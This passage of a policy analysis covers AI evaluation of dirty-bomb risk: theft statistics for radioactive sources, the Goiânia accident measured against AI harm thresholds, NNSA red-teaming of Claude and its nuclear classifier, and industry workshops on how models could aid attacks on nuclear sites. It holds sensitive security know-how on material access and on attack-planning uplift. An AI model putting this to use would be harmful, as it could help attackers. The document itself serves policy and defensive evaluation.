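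The number of stolen sources is a poor measure of danger without their categories. States reported 20 thefts in 2024. According to JAEA's summary, 18 involved industrial sources in categories 4 and 5, and ten of those were still missing. The other two involved category 2 or 3 sources, and the authorities recovered both. The summary also mentions a separate category 2 source that had not been found when the state reported it, and that source matters more for an RDD than all ten of the weaker sources still missing.

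The yearly totals are a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 probably include both states that had nothing to report and states that did not search thoroughly.

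### Fissile material

Only a few dozen countries hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium in any quantity, and they keep it at a small number of military sites, processing plants and research reactors. Guards and barriers protect these sites, and operators have to account for the material by weight. Some research reactors have had much less protection than a weapons depot, but nobody sells the material through commercial catalogs to thousands of hospitals and factories.

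Nuclear material accounts for 14% of the IAEA incidents. This includes ordinary uranium and thorium, which are useless in a bomb without further processing. According to Physics Today, most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

Gupta and colleagues cite figures from a non-public database at the University of Maryland showing that high-threat nuclear material was recovered in 19 of 23 known cases. They treat the four remaining cases as a rough success rate for smugglers (4/23, or about 17%) and use that rate as the threshold for the nuclear part of the Amazon trial.

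Thefts that nobody detected are missing from that calculation, and every one of them was a success for the thief. If there were u of them, the success rate would be

(4 + u) / (23 + u)

Four undetected thefts would raise it to 8 in 27, about 30%, and ten to 14 in 33, about 42%. Nobody knows u. It could be zero, but police have sometimes seized material that no facility had reported missing. In those cases the seizure revealed the theft, so the theft was by definition a recovery. Plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk also measure their stocks with some error, so a small loss can go unnoticed.

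The 17% could also be too high. Unrecovered material may have been lost or thrown away, or may still be with someone who can't find a buyer. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales have succeeded. Even a buyer who obtained a few grams would still be a long way from a weapon.

The recorded figures for radioactive sources are far worse. About 400 of the 730 thefts in the IAEA database happened during authorized transport, and in more than 59% of those the material is still missing. Carriers notice and report lost packages, so unrecovered sources are counted, whereas unnoticed thefts of plutonium are not. Police also have less reason to spend months looking for a weak industrial gauge. The gap between 59% and 17% therefore reflects differences in detection and search effort as well as security, and does not measure how much easier it is to get away with stealing a source.

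### Replacing the source

Some radioactive sources can be replaced with X-ray machines or particle accelerators, which contain no radioactive material and produce radiation only while switched on. A thief who stole one would have nothing to disperse. Hospitals in richer countries have largely moved to accelerators for external radiotherapy, mainly for medical reasons.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security, runs a voluntary program to speed up the replacement of irradiators that use high-activity radioactive sources. It helps hospitals, blood banks and research centers pay for X-ray devices and removes the old sources. In 2018 Congress set a goal of eliminating one common type of blood irradiator by the end of 2027. France and Norway had already replaced theirs.

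Removing the old source matters as much as installing the new machine, because a disused source in a storeroom is still dangerous and gets less attention than one in daily use. Replacement is harder where electricity is unreliable or nobody nearby can repair an accelerator, and some industrial jobs still have no good substitute for a radioactive source. But where replacement works, it protects against the failures that GAO found, because the protection doesn't depend on whether an official asks the right questions or on what an attacker knows or could learn from a chatbot.

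### What this means for testing a model

Evaluators can't find out from a model's answers how well a country controls its radioactive sources, but any estimate of the risk from that model depends on it. In the threat-chain formula, let a be the chance of obtaining suitable material and k the combined chance of all the later steps, so that

P = a × k

If a model improves only the later steps, P rises by the improvement in k multiplied by a. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises k from 10% to 20%. Where controls are strict and a is 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Where controls are weak and a is 20%, it rises from 2% to 4%. The added risk is 20 times larger where controls are weak, even though the model and its test score are the same. A ratio such as the one Vaccaro and colleagues use would not show this difference, because the chance doubles in both cases.

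The Amazon trial separated knowledge from access to material for much of its grading. Gupta and colleagues told the experts to score each step as if every earlier step had succeeded, so a plan did not lose points on later steps because its author had no realistic way of obtaining the material. This is the right way to isolate what knowledge adds. But the experts also had to estimate the chance that the whole plan would work, and were told to rely on their own knowledge of the subject. An expert who had just read GAO's 2022 report might well give a higher figure than one who assumed that every source is kept behind an alarmed door. The average of their estimates therefore depends partly on their assumptions about security, which the reader never sees.

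GAO's tests can't supply the missing number, because they were a handful of attempts on different parts of the system by professional investigators who had no reason to fear arrest. Most of the plotters in the public record were less competent and had more to lose. The tests do show that a is not close to zero for category 3 material in the United States, although many people would assume it is by analogy with plutonium. The industry argument that physical security is the main barrier is therefore much weaker for radioactive sources than for nuclear explosives.

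An evaluator could address this by publishing the score for the later steps separately, then giving the overall risk under two or three stated assumptions about access, each with a country and a date. The date matters because the controls can change while the model stays the same. In 2022, the NRC planned to have its verification rule in force by the end of 2023. Anyone who assumed it would do so would have underestimated the risk ever since, and retesting the model would not have revealed the error.

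## The Goiânia accident measured against AI harm thresholds

GAO and the NRC agree that a dirty bomb would probably kill few people by radiation. They disagree about how much weight to give the contamination it would leave, and lawmakers writing AI legislation now have to answer the same question. Some of the best evidence comes from an accident in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal entered a derelict clinic there and removed part of an old machine for treating cancer. The clinic's operators had left the machine behind about two years earlier without properly notifying the licensing authority. The men did not know what it was, and they broke open the radioactive source while trying to dismantle it.

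The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) is the main account of what followed. A junkyard owner bought the remains, noticed that the material inside glowed blue, and let friends and relatives see and handle it. Several people soon fell ill, but nobody recognized the cause until the end of the month, about two weeks after the theft. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl, and two others survived similar doses. Twenty-eight people suffered radiation burns. Officials screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated.

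Brazilian state prosecutors and a victims' association dispute these figures and put the number of people affected at 1,400 or more, according to *The blue powder entranced. Then it killed* (2018), an article on the anti-nuclear campaign site Beyond Nuclear International. Such a dispute is hard to settle because radiation raises people's later risk of cancers that also occur without it, and doctors can rarely tell which ones it caused.

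The deaths in Goiânia followed days of close contact with material that nobody knew was dangerous. A bomb would bring the emergency services straight away, and the NRC says many of them already carry radiation detectors. Goiânia is therefore probably a pessimistic guide to how many people a dirty bomb would kill by radiation, though it is a better guide to what happens to a city afterwards.

The worst contamination lay within about one square kilometer, but the authorities had to survey 67 square kilometers by helicopter and more than 2,000 kilometers of road by car to be sure of that. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, decontaminated 42 houses and demolished seven. The work lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic meters of waste, or more than 275 truckloads. More than 700 workers took part, according to a summary in the IAEA's bulletin. The waste has to stay isolated for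 300 years (International Radiation Protection Association, *Goiania's Legacy*).

### Losses outside the contaminated area

Petterson (1988), in *The Reality of Perception*, describes fieldwork in Brazil at the height of the panic and again about seven months after the accident. Within two weeks of the announcement, the wholesale value of farm produce from the whole state of Goiás had fallen by half. Prices of textiles and other manufactured goods fell by about 40%. Farmers grew the main crops outside the city, and nobody ever showed that any of these products were contaminated.

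The IAEA reports a smaller fall, of a quarter, in sales of the state's main products. Petterson's 50% describes the first shock, and his average for October and November, a loss of 30% of officially recorded sales, is closer to the IAEA's figure. He put that loss at perhaps $20 million and thought unrecorded sales had lost several times as much. He also reports that competing states exaggerated the danger to push down the price of almost everything Goiás produced.

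The stigma affected people from Goiânia as well as their products. Hotels in other cities turned them away, some airline pilots refused to fly with them on board, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia license plates. More than 8,000 residents asked for official certificates that they were not contaminated. Of the first 60,000 people screened, about 5,000 had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhea, but none of them was contaminated. Petterson attributes the symptoms to stress or allergy. That is probably true of many of them, but he had no comparison group, and people who already have a rash are more likely to queue for a radiation check.

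When technicians from Brazil's nuclear commission surveyed residents of Goiânia, about 90% reported no significant worsening in their standard of living or their work. The serious losses fell on a few families, the state's exporters and its tourist trade.

The effects of an accident in Seattle in May 2019 are better documented. An NNSA subcontractor breached a source while removing an irradiator from a University of Washington research building, as part of the effort to take such sources out of circulation. The release contaminated 13 people, 11 of them internally, according to NNSA's *The 2019 Sealed Source Recovery Incident at the University of Washington*. The university closed the building until April 2021. More than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move, and some looked for jobs elsewhere because they couldn't find another laboratory to take them.

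GAO reports that the NNSA put the total cost at $156 million, including reconstruction and other costs. An earlier figure of about $60 million, in ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 25 No. 01*, covered only the cleanup. The amount of material released was too small to fall under the NRC's stricter security rules. The total cost for this one building was more than three times the loss in recorded sales that Petterson estimated for an entire Brazilian state, even after adjusting his figure for US inflation.

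### Estimates for a deliberate attack

There is little dispute that radiation from a dirty bomb would cause few, if any, prompt deaths. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) draws on a meeting of 18 experts, who thought that prompt deaths and severe radiation injuries were unlikely. The Department of Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* also predicts few prompt deaths, but adds that contamination would raise the long-term risk of cancer.

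Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that models such attacks for the National Nuclear Security Administration, estimated in 2017 and 2018 that a dirty bomb could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage and economic losses. Most of this would be what the Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls socioeconomic costs, including evacuation, cleanup and the loss of access to homes and businesses. GAO also used an estimate of about 1,500 deaths during the evacuation, which would be nearly all the predicted deaths.

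The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* calls GAO's assumptions faulty, and Euronews (2019) reported the agency's complaint that GAO had relied on unlikely scenarios and selected expert opinions. The NRC also objects that GAO's estimate of evacuation deaths is based on Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami had already wrecked roads and public services. Official American advice after a dirty bomb is to go indoors and stay there, and the NRC argues that people who follow it are unlikely to die in an evacuation. It also expects the worst contamination to stay within a small area around the blast, and says the city would return to full access as quickly as possible.

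The NRC's argument about evacuation deaths is more convincing. Fukushima is a poor model for a city whose hospitals and roads still work, and 1,500 deaths looks more like a worst case than a central estimate. It is uncertain how many people would stay indoors. In Goiânia, more than a tenth of the city's population turned up for screening, although officials had tried to discourage unnecessary visits. But queuing at a stadium to be checked is much less dangerous than many people fleeing by car at once.

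The evidence on cost favors GAO. The NRC expects a quick return to normal, but a small release in Seattle shut a single building for almost two years, even without a crime scene, panic or a shortage of experts. That doesn't confirm the $30 billion figure. Sandia's estimates come from models of particular American cities, and there has been no real attack to check them against.

### The cleanup standard

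Much of the disagreement about cost depends on how much remaining radiation is considered acceptable. An average person receives a radiation dose of two or three millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources. The physicist who discovered the Goiânia accident had to decide within hours which houses to evacuate. He based his limit on 5 mSv a year, which was then the limit for public exposure under normal conditions. Under international guidance at the time, authorities would not normally consider evacuation below 50 mSv a year and would almost certainly order it above 500.

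After about a week, officials raised the evacuation limit fourfold to account for factors such as the time people spend away from home, but they still aimed to keep doses below 5 mSv a year. The IAEA judged the early limits "extremely restrictive", at roughly a tenth of the lowest level at which international guidance recommended action. It blamed political and social pressure for this strictness, and attributed the large volume of waste directly to these limits and the similarly strict ones used during the cleanup.

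A simplified calculation shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose the yearly dose at a distance r from the center of the contamination is c/r², where c depends on the size of the release. If L is the highest dose the authorities will accept, they have to clean everything out to the distance at which c/r² equals L, and the area inside that distance is

A = πc / L

A limit ten times stricter makes the area ten times larger for the same release. Real contamination is patchier, and in Goiânia some of it traveled to other towns in bundles of waste paper for recycling. But the general relationship holds, so two competent analysts who assume different limits can estimate very different costs for the same attack.

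A looser limit would not necessarily save all of that money. If residents don't believe a district is safe, they will stay away whatever the regulations allow, and empty buildings will replace cleanup as the cost. Residents of Goiânia judged whether their homes were clean by whether the radiation workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee, and managers encouraged the workers to accept.

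Estimates also depend on whose losses they include. When buyers avoided cloth from Goiás, many of them presumably bought it from another state. Part of Goiás's loss was therefore another state's gain, and the loss to Brazil as a whole was smaller. An estimate that counts every canceled order in the affected district will be higher than one that also accounts for the sales gained elsewhere.

### Thresholds in laws and company frameworks

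A harm threshold is the number of casualties or amount of damage above which a law or company framework counts an outcome as catastrophic or severe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. One way a model can contribute under the law is by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

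New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments aligned its definition of harm with California's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher threshold, counting harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is one of five criteria OpenAI uses to choose the risks it tracks most closely.

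The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no numerical threshold for harm. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess, among other risks, whether their models could enable CBRN attacks or accidents, but they set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also covers reporting serious incidents, which under the EU's AI Act can include a single death or serious harm to property or the environment.

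The table compares the scale of the Goiânia accident with these definitions. It leaves out the cause, because the accident involved no AI model or weapon.

| Rule | Met by casualties? | Met by cost? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (more than 50 people or $1 billion) | No, unless every overnight hospital stay counts as a serious injury | Probably not in Goiânia; possibly in an expensive city |
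| New York, RAISE Act as amended (same figures) | Same as California | Same as California |
| OpenAI, 2025 (thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars) | No | No |
| EU code of practice (no number) | Depends on the developer's criteria; one death is enough for a serious incident | Depends on the developer's criteria; serious harm to property or the environment is enough for a serious incident |

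The four deaths and 28 cases of burns involved at most 32 people, which is below California's threshold. But Petterson counted 64 people who spent at least one night in hospital. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so whether an accident on this scale qualifies could depend on whether a court would count people kept overnight for observation as seriously injured. Both counts are below New York's original threshold of 100.

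Later cancers raise a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack exposed 120,000 people to 10 mSv each. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per 1,000 mSv, which gives

120,000 × (10 / 1,000) × 0.05 = 60 deaths

The 60 predicted deaths exceed California's threshold, but nobody could ever identify the people who died, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against predicting deaths from small doses in this way. If a law doesn't specify whether such deaths count, two evaluators can apply it correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

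The cost of the Goiânia accident is uncertain, but it was probably below $1 billion. US prices have roughly tripled since 1987, so the $20 million in recorded lost sales would be about $60 million today. The unrecorded losses, the fall in property values and the cleanup would have to total more than 15 times that amount to reach the $1 billion threshold. Contamination on the same scale in a rich city could cost more than that. The authorities in Goiânia identified seven main contaminated sites. If each had cost as much as the contamination of the Seattle building, the total would have been $1.09 billion.

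Whether the accident meets a threshold depends on the kinds of loss the threshold covers as well as on the dollar figure. OpenAI counts "economic damage", which plainly includes lost trade. SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property. Its definition of property includes intangible property, but bookings that hotels never received are hard to describe as property that was damaged or lost. Most of the harm that Petterson recorded might therefore not count under the California law.

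For an attack like those in Sandia's models, this would hardly matter. Property damage would pass $1 billion if it made up about 4% of the estimated $24 billion to $30 billion, and contaminated buildings alone could probably account for that. Whether the attack also passed the casualty threshold would depend largely on the disputed evacuation deaths or on the explosion. The two bombs at the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260 without any radioactive material.

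The same attack would fall well short of OpenAI's financial threshold. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, Sandia's highest estimate is about a seventh of that. Only the estimate of 1,500 evacuation deaths comes near "thousands", and it is the least well-supported figure in the debate. Almost no plausible RDD would therefore meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though many would meet California's.

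SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. For an RDD, this exclusion could matter more than the threshold. An attack might cost $30 billion and still fall outside the law's definition if the model had only repeated information the attacker could have found in a library.

### Whether contamination and fear should count

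If the point of an RDD is to contaminate and frighten, a definition of catastrophe based only on deaths will miss most of its effects. The NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security already consider economic and social damage when deciding what to protect. The National Academies argued in 2021 that small releases can have serious and lasting social and economic effects, and that a system that addresses only direct radiation injuries may not protect society adequately. GAO points out that insurers generally exclude or restrict cover for radiological attacks, so much of the cost would fall on the people affected or on the government.

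In 2010 the NRC joined other federal agencies in endorsing a broader definition of a "significant" dirty bomb, which includes economic damage. But it has never used that definition to write its security rules, and it said in 2014 that considering such damage would be "a significant change" in its basic assumptions. These positions may be consistent, because a regulator can accept that a loss is serious without believing it should make every user of a radioactive source pay to prevent it.

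There are good arguments against counting these effects. The economic damage from an attack depends partly on later news coverage, while the number of deaths does not. If officials panic and set a limit ten times too strict, they could turn a costly incident into a "catastrophe" without any change in the weapon. Counting fear itself would be even worse, because a convincing hoax could then qualify with no radioactive material. Terrorist groups would also learn that they could achieve an officially recognized catastrophe by frightening people.

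A low financial threshold also covers many other events. Hurricanes regularly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage, and a bad software update can cost companies several billion. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. A company that treated every billion-dollar risk like an engineered pandemic would have less time to work on preventing one.

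These objections are much stronger against fear than against contamination. A family loses its house when the authorities demolish it, however cautious the order was, and a laboratory that closes for two years loses that much work. These losses of property and income should count just as they would if a fire had caused them. The number of people who were frightened shouldn't count as damage in itself, but the estimate should separately include any illness that fear causes and any income it destroys that nobody else gains.

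An assessment of an AI model could report deaths, serious injuries, property losses and wider economic losses separately, along with the cleanup limit used to calculate them. Readers could then apply either California's threshold or OpenAI's. Tests built around casualties alone can't supply all four figures. Amazon's trial gave its participants a casualty goal. That suits chemical and biological weapons well, but for an RDD it focuses both the plan and the expert's grading on casualties, the effect the weapon is least likely to have.

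## Classified US tests and the 2025 industry workshops

Governments hold much of the expertise on radiological and nuclear weapons and keep a good deal of it secret. In the United States, the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories hold most of it. NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, and neither the agency nor the company has published the findings. To judge whether these tests treat an RDD separately from a nuclear explosive, outsiders have to rely on presidential orders, press statements and one product announcement.

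### How two risks became one task

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the whole CBRN grouping to describe the models that most worried the government. But when it told the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether models could produce certain threats, it listed nuclear, biological, chemical and a few others, and did not include radiological threats.

In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, telling the NNSA to seek, within 120 days, the ability to run rapid, systematic tests of AI models' "capacity to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks" (White House, 2024). The NNSA was to have facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, an interface for human red teams and a secure way of receiving models from the companies.

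The Department of Energy also had to complete its first evaluation of the "radiological and nuclear knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model. It had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can add abilities or reveal ones the supplied version does not show. Every year it had to send the president a summary of its findings, recommend any corrective action and judge whether its methods were adequate. The wording did not require a separate result for radiological risk.

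The memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute responsible for unclassified tests before release. These would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and other risks, "not including nuclear risk", which went to the Department of Energy. The exclusion doesn't mention radiological risk, so read literally, it left the institute free to run unclassified tests of whether models could help with RDDs. The Department of Energy read the memorandum more broadly. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced that the NNSA would lead the whole government's testing of frontier models for both nuclear and radiological risk.

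The memorandum doesn't explain why it groups nuclear and radiological risks together, but the reason is probably administrative. The NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile, helps hospitals replace radioactive sources, and sends specialists to radiological emergencies. It therefore makes sense to assign both risks to one agency, but that doesn't mean a single test or verdict will be adequate for both.

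### Two revocations, seventeen months apart

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The revocation did not cancel NSM-25, so the NNSA's instructions stayed in force throughout 2025. They ended on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

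The new memorandum is mostly meant to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. Its public text doesn't mention testing models for nuclear or radiological risk. It gives the secretary of energy a part in partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, but those partnerships are meant to protect American models from theft and copying. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, but doesn't criticize the weapons tests. A classified annex was due by early September and could have given the testing back to the NNSA without the public knowing.

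The NNSA may not need a presidential order to continue testing, since it was already testing Claude six months before NSM-25 existed. The public record shows an end to the requirements on that testing, which were the 30-day limit, the yearly report to the president, and the duty to say whether the methods were any good. If testing is voluntary, the NNSA can stop when money or staff run short.

Limited money and equipment seem to have been a problem. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million federal investment in the NNSA that began in December 2025. It says the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". NSM-25 had set a deadline of February 2025 for rapid testing, so the NNSA still lacked this capability about ten months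 after the deadline. The money is split among three projects, including one that tracks wildfires and one that modernizes a tool for assessing radiological emergencies. The AI project's description mentions only nuclear security, which may or may not include RDDs.

Other agencies have clearer assignments:

| Body | Public role in late 2026 | Radiological content |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Voluntary tests before release, focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Not among its stated priorities |
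| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities | None stated |
| NNSA, Energy Department | Tests of Claude since 2024; no public presidential assignment since June 2026 | Part of its 2024 assignment; results unpublished |

CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the three priorities in its account of CAISI's agreements with major developers. CAISI also oversees TRAINS, an interagency task force that the government set up in November 2024. Its original subjects included radiological and nuclear security. The Energy Department and its laboratories were founding members, so their experts could still contribute to CAISI's tests through the task force.

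A June 2026 executive order gave the NSA its role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order creates a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

After the defense secretary moved in March 2026 to remove Anthropic from military work, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that other agencies, including the NSA, had continued to work with the company. The NSA and the NNSA are different agencies, so this is not evidence about the NNSA. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but waivers of up to a year are allowed for purposes including testing and evaluation. The NNSA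 could therefore probably keep testing Claude whatever happens to Anthropic's other government business.

### What outsiders know about the tests

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA public in November 2024. NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment and were moving on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said AI needed to be tested for outputs that might "represent nuclear or radiological risks". Her statement is the best public evidence that the tests covered radiological questions. Anthropic describes the same work more narrowly, as an assessment of "nuclear proliferation risks", which normally means the spread of nuclear explosives.

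Neither description gives the number of questions, the share about RDDs, what counted as a worrying answer, or the baseline, if there was one. Axios wondered whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, and this one did. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or harmless. Axios covered the announcement the same day in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

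According to Anthropic, NNSA staff drew on a year of red-teaming to write a list of warning signs and kept it at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

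These figures say a little more than Anthropic spelled out. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. The share of prompts that were concerning must therefore have been about

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of them. Anthropic gives no separate figure for radiological prompts, so readers can't tell from the published percentages whether the set included any prompts about RDDs or, if it did, whether the classifier caught all of them or missed every one.

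It is hard to tell from the design whether the safeguard covers radiological dispersal devices (RDDs). Anthropic says the NNSA's list separates worrying conversations about "nuclear weapons development" from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. An RDD fits neither group, since it is not a nuclear weapon and its material comes from civilian uses such as medicine. Salem (2025) wrote in a trade press article, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, that the safeguard would also withhold information that could help someone build a dirty bomb. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention dirty bombs and describes a tool that monitors a percentage of conversations. Salem may have learned more from the company or may have read "nuclear" in the broad sense common in this field.

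Anthropic's safety reports give much more detail about biology than about radiological and nuclear risks. The report on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, puts radiological and nuclear risks under a single heading but includes thresholds and scores for its biology evaluations. For example, Anthropic reports that the model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes the misuse protections as chemical and biological and calls the relevant tier "CB-1". The company may have concluded that radiological and nuclear risks matter less, or it may be leaving them to the NNSA.

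### The objection from training data

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and is critical of the classifier. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. In summarizing her view, the AI Now Institute calls the company's promise both a magic trick and "security theater".

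Anthropic argues that models are becoming more capable, that a private company can't judge secret information by itself, and that it is better to build the monitoring before it is urgently needed. It also offers some evidence that the classifier works. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. In ordinary use it also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second tool then identified as discussion of the news.

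None of that answers Khlaaf's objection. Catching a worrying question helps spot people with bad intentions, but it doesn't show that Claude's answer would have been dangerous. She is also right that a secret test that finds nothing dangerous is ambiguous, because the model might lack the knowledge or the testers might have failed to draw it out.

Her argument is weakest where it assumes that a model can reveal only secrets that were in its training data. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using public information. According to Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government then classified his work. Nobody ever tested whether the design would work, but officials evidently thought it was worth suppressing. If a student could get that far from public sources, a model that reasons well about physics might too.

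The argument doesn't apply to an RDD, because knowledge about radiation and radioactive sources is in textbooks, safety manuals and accident reports. A model trained on a large part of the internet has presumably read much of it. It is uncertain whether the model adds anything to what a person could find without it, and a classifier can't determine that.

### Why secrecy fits one subject better

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret as soon as it exists, no matter who thought of it. An AI company can't legally collect correct answers on weapon design and grade its model against them, so it needs a government partner with the right clearances. The government can't publish a transcript in which a model got something right. Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA is an understandable response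 to this law.

Radiation has too many civilian uses for similar secrecy. Nurses, factory inspectors and firefighters have to know how to work near radioactive material, and the IAEA published its account of Goiânia so that others could learn from the accident. Governments do keep some radiological information secret, such as the defenses of particular sites and intelligence about plots. NSM-25 directed the NNSA to use both "restricted data", the legal term for information that is classified from the moment it is created, and "relevant classified threat information". For RDDs the threat information is probably more useful, because evaluators could use it to judge which attackers and plans are realistic. They would rarely need it to decide whether a model's answer about radiation is correct.

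If a model correctly answers a question about weapon design whose answer is secret, that is itself evidence of uplift, because someone using only an ordinary search engine would normally have failed. A correct answer about how hospitals use radioactive sources isn't evidence of uplift until the evaluator knows how easily someone could have looked it up. The public wording of NSM-25 covers a model's knowledge and capabilities but doesn't mention a comparison with people who lack the model. This omission might do little harm for nuclear explosives, but it would make a radiological result almost impossible to interpret.

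Combining the subjects also makes the radiological half of the test as secret as the nuclear half. Some caution would be sensible even if they were separate, since an attacker could use a detailed score to choose a model and learn which steps it is good at. The Frontier Model Forum says it will publish nuclear and radiological material only after experts have reviewed it. But Anthropic publishes biology scores, test by test, for a kind of weapon that could kill far more people than an RDD. Publishing one overall radiological result, with its baseline and the date of the test, therefore seems unlikely to do harm. The NNSA may have a good reason for withholding it, but has not made that reason public.

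### The workshops with the Vienna Center

In the second half of 2025, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organization, brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. Experts there warned that it would be hard to make progress on weapon design without extensive nuclear expertise and classified information, so the group concentrated on an earlier stage, the security of nuclear materials and the sites that hold them.

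In the center's December 2025 paper, Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings, in July and October, and several consultations. The Forum's account, published in January 2026, also mentions in-person workshops. The Forum paid for the series, though Lackner and Kara present their conclusions as independent. Neither paper reports an experiment on a model, so both are best read as summaries of what a group of specialists thought.

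The specialists repeatedly named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that caused serious harm to people and the environment. They did not list an attack with a stolen medical or industrial source, but the workshops were about nuclear materials and facilities, and the participants did not compare RDDs with these outcomes and find RDDs less serious.

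The Frontier Model Forum then identified three capabilities that could in theory weaken the security of nuclear sites:

- **Combining information.** A model could put together scattered public documents about a site and notice weaknesses that few people would have the time or expertise to find.
- **Planning.** It could help someone develop and refine a complicated attack.
- **Manipulation.** It could produce convincing false messages or data to deceive staff or to recruit an insider.

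The Forum points out that none of these is specific to nuclear sites. All of them would also worry the operator of a dam or a chemical plant. Lackner and Kara report general agreement that a model would help most with choosing a target and planning, and less with carrying out the attack, since an attacker would probably still need to enter the most dangerous facilities in person. Some of the experts doubted how much of this was new, because earlier software could also sift large amounts of data. Models have improved a good deal since those meetings, so that doubt may be less justified now.

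The Forum therefore suggested that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites might matter more than testing AI models. Lackner and Kara similarly expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, while a site remains well guarded whichever model an attacker uses.

### Radioactive sources outside guarded sites

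Lackner and Kara excluded facilities with high-activity radioactive sources from their study, but they state that the same reasoning applies there. They must be right about some facilities. A plant that sterilizes medical equipment with a very strong source has walls, alarms and a security plan, and it makes sense to ask whether a model could help someone defeat them. But most steps in the Forum's argument are weaker for the wider population of sources.

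| Step in the argument | Fissile material | Radioactive sources |
|---|---|---|
| Material is the main obstacle | Well supported | Doubtful after Mosul |
| The material is behind several layers of security | Usually | At some sites only |
| An attacker has to defeat those layers | Almost always | GAO's investigators did not have to |
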